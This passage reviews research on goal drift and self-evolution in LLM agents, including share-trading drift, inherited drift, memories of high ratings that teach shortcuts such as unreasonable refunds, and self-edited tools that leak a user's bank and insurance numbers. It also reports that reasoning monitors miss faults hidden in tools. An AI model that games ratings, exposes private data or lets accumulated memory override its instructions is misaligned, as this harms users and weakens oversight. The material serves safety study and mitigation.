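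The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit. Messages also worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm. Some of this drift may therefore come from values the models learned in training rather than from forgetting the goal.

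In a harder version, the agent had a temporary goal of pursuing profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that this had happened and go back to minimising emissions. Maya might tell her assistant to ignore the budget until the end of the holidays. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the longest runs passed 100,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, and in the hardest conditions it was only slightly slow to sell its old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of just 16 quarters. In general, agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

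To find out why longer histories caused more drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own past replies with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, such as buying for profit after 64 quarters of doing so.

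The evidence for pattern-matching is weaker than the report's conclusion that it is the primary mechanism. An agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing any other goal. Most of the correlations between the random-string test and the original drift were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

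Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing as a conversation gets longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off in both synthetic and realistic conversations, and modelled it as a balance between opposing forces. In a simplified version with invented numbers, if each message adds 1 point of drift and the original instructions, still in the context, remove 20% of the accumulated drift, it settles at 1/0.2 = 5 points. If a reminder of the goal raises the correction to 40%, drift settles at 2.5 points.

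### Drift picked up from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the share-trading experiment with newer models. It scored the portfolio every quarter, so an agent's score could return to zero after a lapse. For a fully invested fund, the score is the fraction of its money in the wrong shares. When the goal was profit and the pressure favoured the environment, GPT-4o-mini drifted again, but the seven newer models and variants stayed at or near zero for 30 quarters.

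The researchers then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. The instructions still said to maximise profit, but the context now held 30 quarters in which an agent had increasingly departed from that goal. In another test, GPT-4o-mini had a temporary environmental goal for 16 or 32 quarters, followed by ten quarters in which it should have returned to maximising profit. Each newer model had ten quarters to correct the drift. The table shows the results for six of the newer models.

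| Model | Taking over a drifted run | After a 16-quarter temporary goal | After a 32-quarter temporary goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the goal | Returned to zero drift | Returned to zero drift |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | Did not reliably return | Did not reliably return |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Recognised the goal but fell short | Returned to zero drift | Did not reliably return |
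| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Recognised the goal but fell short | Did not reliably return | Did not reliably return |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Did not reliably return | Did not reliably return |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Did not reliably return | Did not reliably return |

Most of the models that failed after a temporary goal could state the right goal. They put new money into profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. This is a milder fault than pursuing the wrong goal, but Menon and colleagues count it as drift because the instructions told the agent to use the whole budget, including money already invested. Maya's assistant would make the same mistake if it went back to shopping carefully after the holidays but didn't cancel the weekly cheese box from its holiday order.

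An agent can also be misled by its own history. When the researchers changed the goal in the instructions after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old one. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude with reasoning. An assistant that behaved like the first two might keep filling £79 baskets after Maya lowered the limit to £60.

A model's tendency to put its standing instructions above other messages was a poor predictor of its resistance to drift. The researchers measured this tendency by adding a user message that flatly contradicted the instructions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the instructions in 100% of runs. Qwen3-235B came next, but it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models consistently followed the user, yet often resisted drift better than Qwen did.

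Results also depended on the setting. When agents managed the queue in a simulated hospital emergency room, nearly all the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The agents were instructed to put insured patients first but were under pressure to put the sickest first, so doing so counted as drift. A drift score measures how far an agent departs from its instructions, and a higher score doesn't always mean a worse outcome.

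### How a good rating becomes a bad rule

Memory can carry a mistake from one session to the next, even if each session starts with a short context. This could happen if an assistant learns from its highly rated orders.

1. Maya has guests on Friday, and the assistant adds a £6 box of chocolates that she hadn't asked for. She is delighted and gives the order five stars.
2. The system stores a note saying that adding chocolates earned five stars. The note doesn't mention the guests.
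3. The following week she asks for her usual shop. The search returns the note because it also concerns a weekly shop, and the model adds chocolates again.
4. She doesn't want to seem ungrateful, so she gives five stars again, and the system stores a second note that agrees with the first.

The assistant now adds treats every week, even when they take the bill over £80. Remembering only the successful orders makes this rule look better than it is. If the assistant added treats to 20 orders and Maya rated five of them five stars, the true success rate would be 25%, but a memory of only five-star orders would show five successes out of five.

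Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed something similar in a simulated customer-service agent. They call it misevolution when an agent's own learning makes it behave in harmful or unintended ways, without an attacker. Every ten rounds they gave the agent ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. One episode can therefore be enough to change an agent's behaviour, but this was a single history with few test requests, so we can't tell from it how often that happens.

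The researchers also wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a record of past actions and ratings that made a shortcut look successful. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the record. Because the records were designed to favour the shortcut, these rates measure how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often an agent's memory becomes misleading.

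In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 40 such cases on 11 newer models. The table shows five of these models' percentages of unsafe responses without and with the memories.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
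| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 40 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that the memories never affected, and GPT-5.2 was unaffected in finance. The sales figures are harder to interpret because most models often gave unsafe responses in sales cases even without memories. Each case also accounts for about ten percentage points in its column, so small differences mean little.

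Claude was not resistant to everything it might accumulate. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, it wrote a software tool for one task and, in 40% of cases, reused it unsafely in a later, more sensitive task. The same model with reasoning had also fallen short after taking over GPT-4o-mini's portfolio.

Memory can make an agent less cautious even when it contains nothing about ratings or customers. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down the strategies it had learned. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. With the strategies, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and unsafe outcomes rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of requests led to neither a refusal nor an unsafe outcome. The model's weights didn't change. The comparison doesn't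 show whether the advice in the strategies caused the change or any long text about fixing code would have had the same effect.

Accumulated experience can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could edit the files that governed their own behaviour. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tested each against 30 attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 23.3% to 13.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For each of the other two models, one fewer attack succeeded. Many Moltbook posts discussed security, so the agents had warnings to learn from.

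### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that trains its own weights can change more gradually. Shao and colleagues studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, the models responded safely to harmful requests less and less often, although their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Kongsilp's shopping agents, which trained nightly, instead lost the skill they were training for.

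In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a system improved its procedure for writing code without changing its weights. It went from generating one answer to generating three and combining them. The rate of unsafe outcomes on harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, because the combining step favoured more detailed answers, and the most detailed ones were often the most harmful. If the three attempts were independent and the system always picked a harmful one when there was one, the rate would be 1 − 0.456³, or about 91%. A step that picks the best of three recipes for Maya could make an unsafe answer more likely in the same way.

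*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of self-rewriting. The agent was a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Depending on the test, it could edit its standing instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its tools. In each of 48 sequences, the agent first did ordinary tasks and could then update itself in response to feedback. The researchers then prevented further updates and tested the agent alongside a copy that had never updated itself, using later tasks that could be completed safely.

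One agent had learned from insurance paperwork to always include full membership numbers in administrative documents. When the user later wanted to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, the agent added her insurance and bank account numbers to the message. Her request had asked for those details, so the agent was partly doing as it was told, but a copy that had never updated itself withheld them. Rules with words like "always" often overrode the more general safety instructions in the same file.

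Across three models, updating raised the agents' completion rate on later tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%. The updated agents also had safety failures in 43.9% of tests, while the frozen copies had none. This gap exaggerates the effect of updating because the researchers revised the tasks to find cases where the updated agent failed and the frozen one did not, so the 0% is largely a result of that selection.

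A fairer comparison includes every version of the tasks that the search tried. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the frozen ones 833 (24%). The difference is statistically significant but much smaller. Even this sample is biased towards failures in the updated agents, because the search targeted them.

In the selected tests, the failure rate was 55.8% for agents that edited their tools and 37–39% for those that edited their instructions or memory procedures. One rewritten tool, for example, hid private details only on request instead of by default. The failure rate also varied by model. When agents edited their memory procedures, Grok 4.3 failed 18.8% of the tests and Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0%.

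### Reminding the agent of its goal

Restating the goal is the easiest remedy. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, adding that it was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated drift under pressure, but most models still drifted after being given a temporary goal. Menon and colleagues added a sentence saying that the budget included money already invested. This made little difference to most models but helped GPT-5-mini a lot, which suggests that some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions.

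Strong wording may also prevent useful adaptation. The share-trading agents had instructions to ignore the competing goal completely. An assistant told to keep the bill under £80 and ignore everything else might refuse to go over that limit when Maya says she has guests and doesn't mind paying more. Frequent reminders would also keep repeating her old budget after her circumstances changed. Neither study measured these problems, because both counted any departure from the stated goal as a failure.

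It can also help to remind an agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. When Shao and colleagues did this, their coding agent's unsafe outcomes fell from 20.6% to 13.1% and its refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the cases with misleading ratings, unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. However, the reminder may also lead an agent to make less use of helpful memories.

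The same kind of reminder was unreliable in Liu and colleagues' tests. It cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in service. For Kimi K2 and one other model, the rate in sales rose from 80% to 100%. A developer would have to test the reminder on each model and task before relying on it.

### Checking changes and undoing them

Reviewing each note before it enters memory could stop the assistant from turning the chocolates into a rule. The reviewer might keep the useful part by limiting the note to weeks when guests are coming. These studies didn't measure such a review. The nearest evidence is Kongsilp's message filter, which misclassified far fewer failures as successes but left only about two lessons a day. Maya could check the notes herself, but she uses an assistant partly to avoid this kind of work.

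Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities and checking it again before using it for a different purpose, but they did not test this. They did test telling agents to assess outside software before adopting it, which raised one model's refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%. All 371 projects in the test contained malicious code, so the result doesn't show how many useful tools the agent would also reject.

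Das and colleagues tested a check at a later stage, in which a monitor read Kimi K2.5's reasoning and flagged responses that looked likely to do harm. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the harmful responses from agents that had edited their tools, because the reasoning can look innocent when the fault is in the tool. The monitor also needs access to the model's reasoning, which some companies hide.

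A developer could instead keep a frozen copy of the agent and compare its behaviour with the current version's. In Das and colleagues' wider count, only the updated agent failed in 514 cases, only the frozen one failed in 242, and both failed in 591. A comparison can reveal only cases where the two differ, so it would miss the 591 shared failures, which are more than half of the updated agent's 1,105. When only one of them failed, it was the frozen copy about a third of the time.

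Running both versions takes roughly twice as much computing. Using the frozen copy's answer whenever the two disagree would also discard much of what the agent has learned, and with it the rise in completed tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%. In Maya's case, the frozen copy would still order coffee.

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version of the memory, tools or weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists memory among the things a developer could roll back, but says that records of rollbacks in deployed systems are not yet routine. None of the experiments here measured how well rollback works. Rollback should suit the customer-service agent, whose logs pointed to a particular refund between rounds 50 and 60. Restoring the version from round 50 would erase ten rounds of its learning.

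The gradual decline under self-training has no such obvious point to return to, because any safer earlier version has also had less training. Shao and colleagues instead tried adding safety training afterwards. This raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level, and required extra computing.

Rolling back an agent's memory is harder when a problem is discovered late. Suppose the note about chocolates enters memory in week 10 and Maya notices the bills in week 30. Restoring the memory from week 9 would also erase what the assistant has since learned about her going off coffee. Deleting only the chocolates note would preserve that, but the assistant may have written other notes because of the chocolates note, and the developer would need a record of which ones. Das and colleagues' method can attribute a failure to an agent's updates as a whole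 but not to a particular update, so developers can't yet use it to identify which note to delete.
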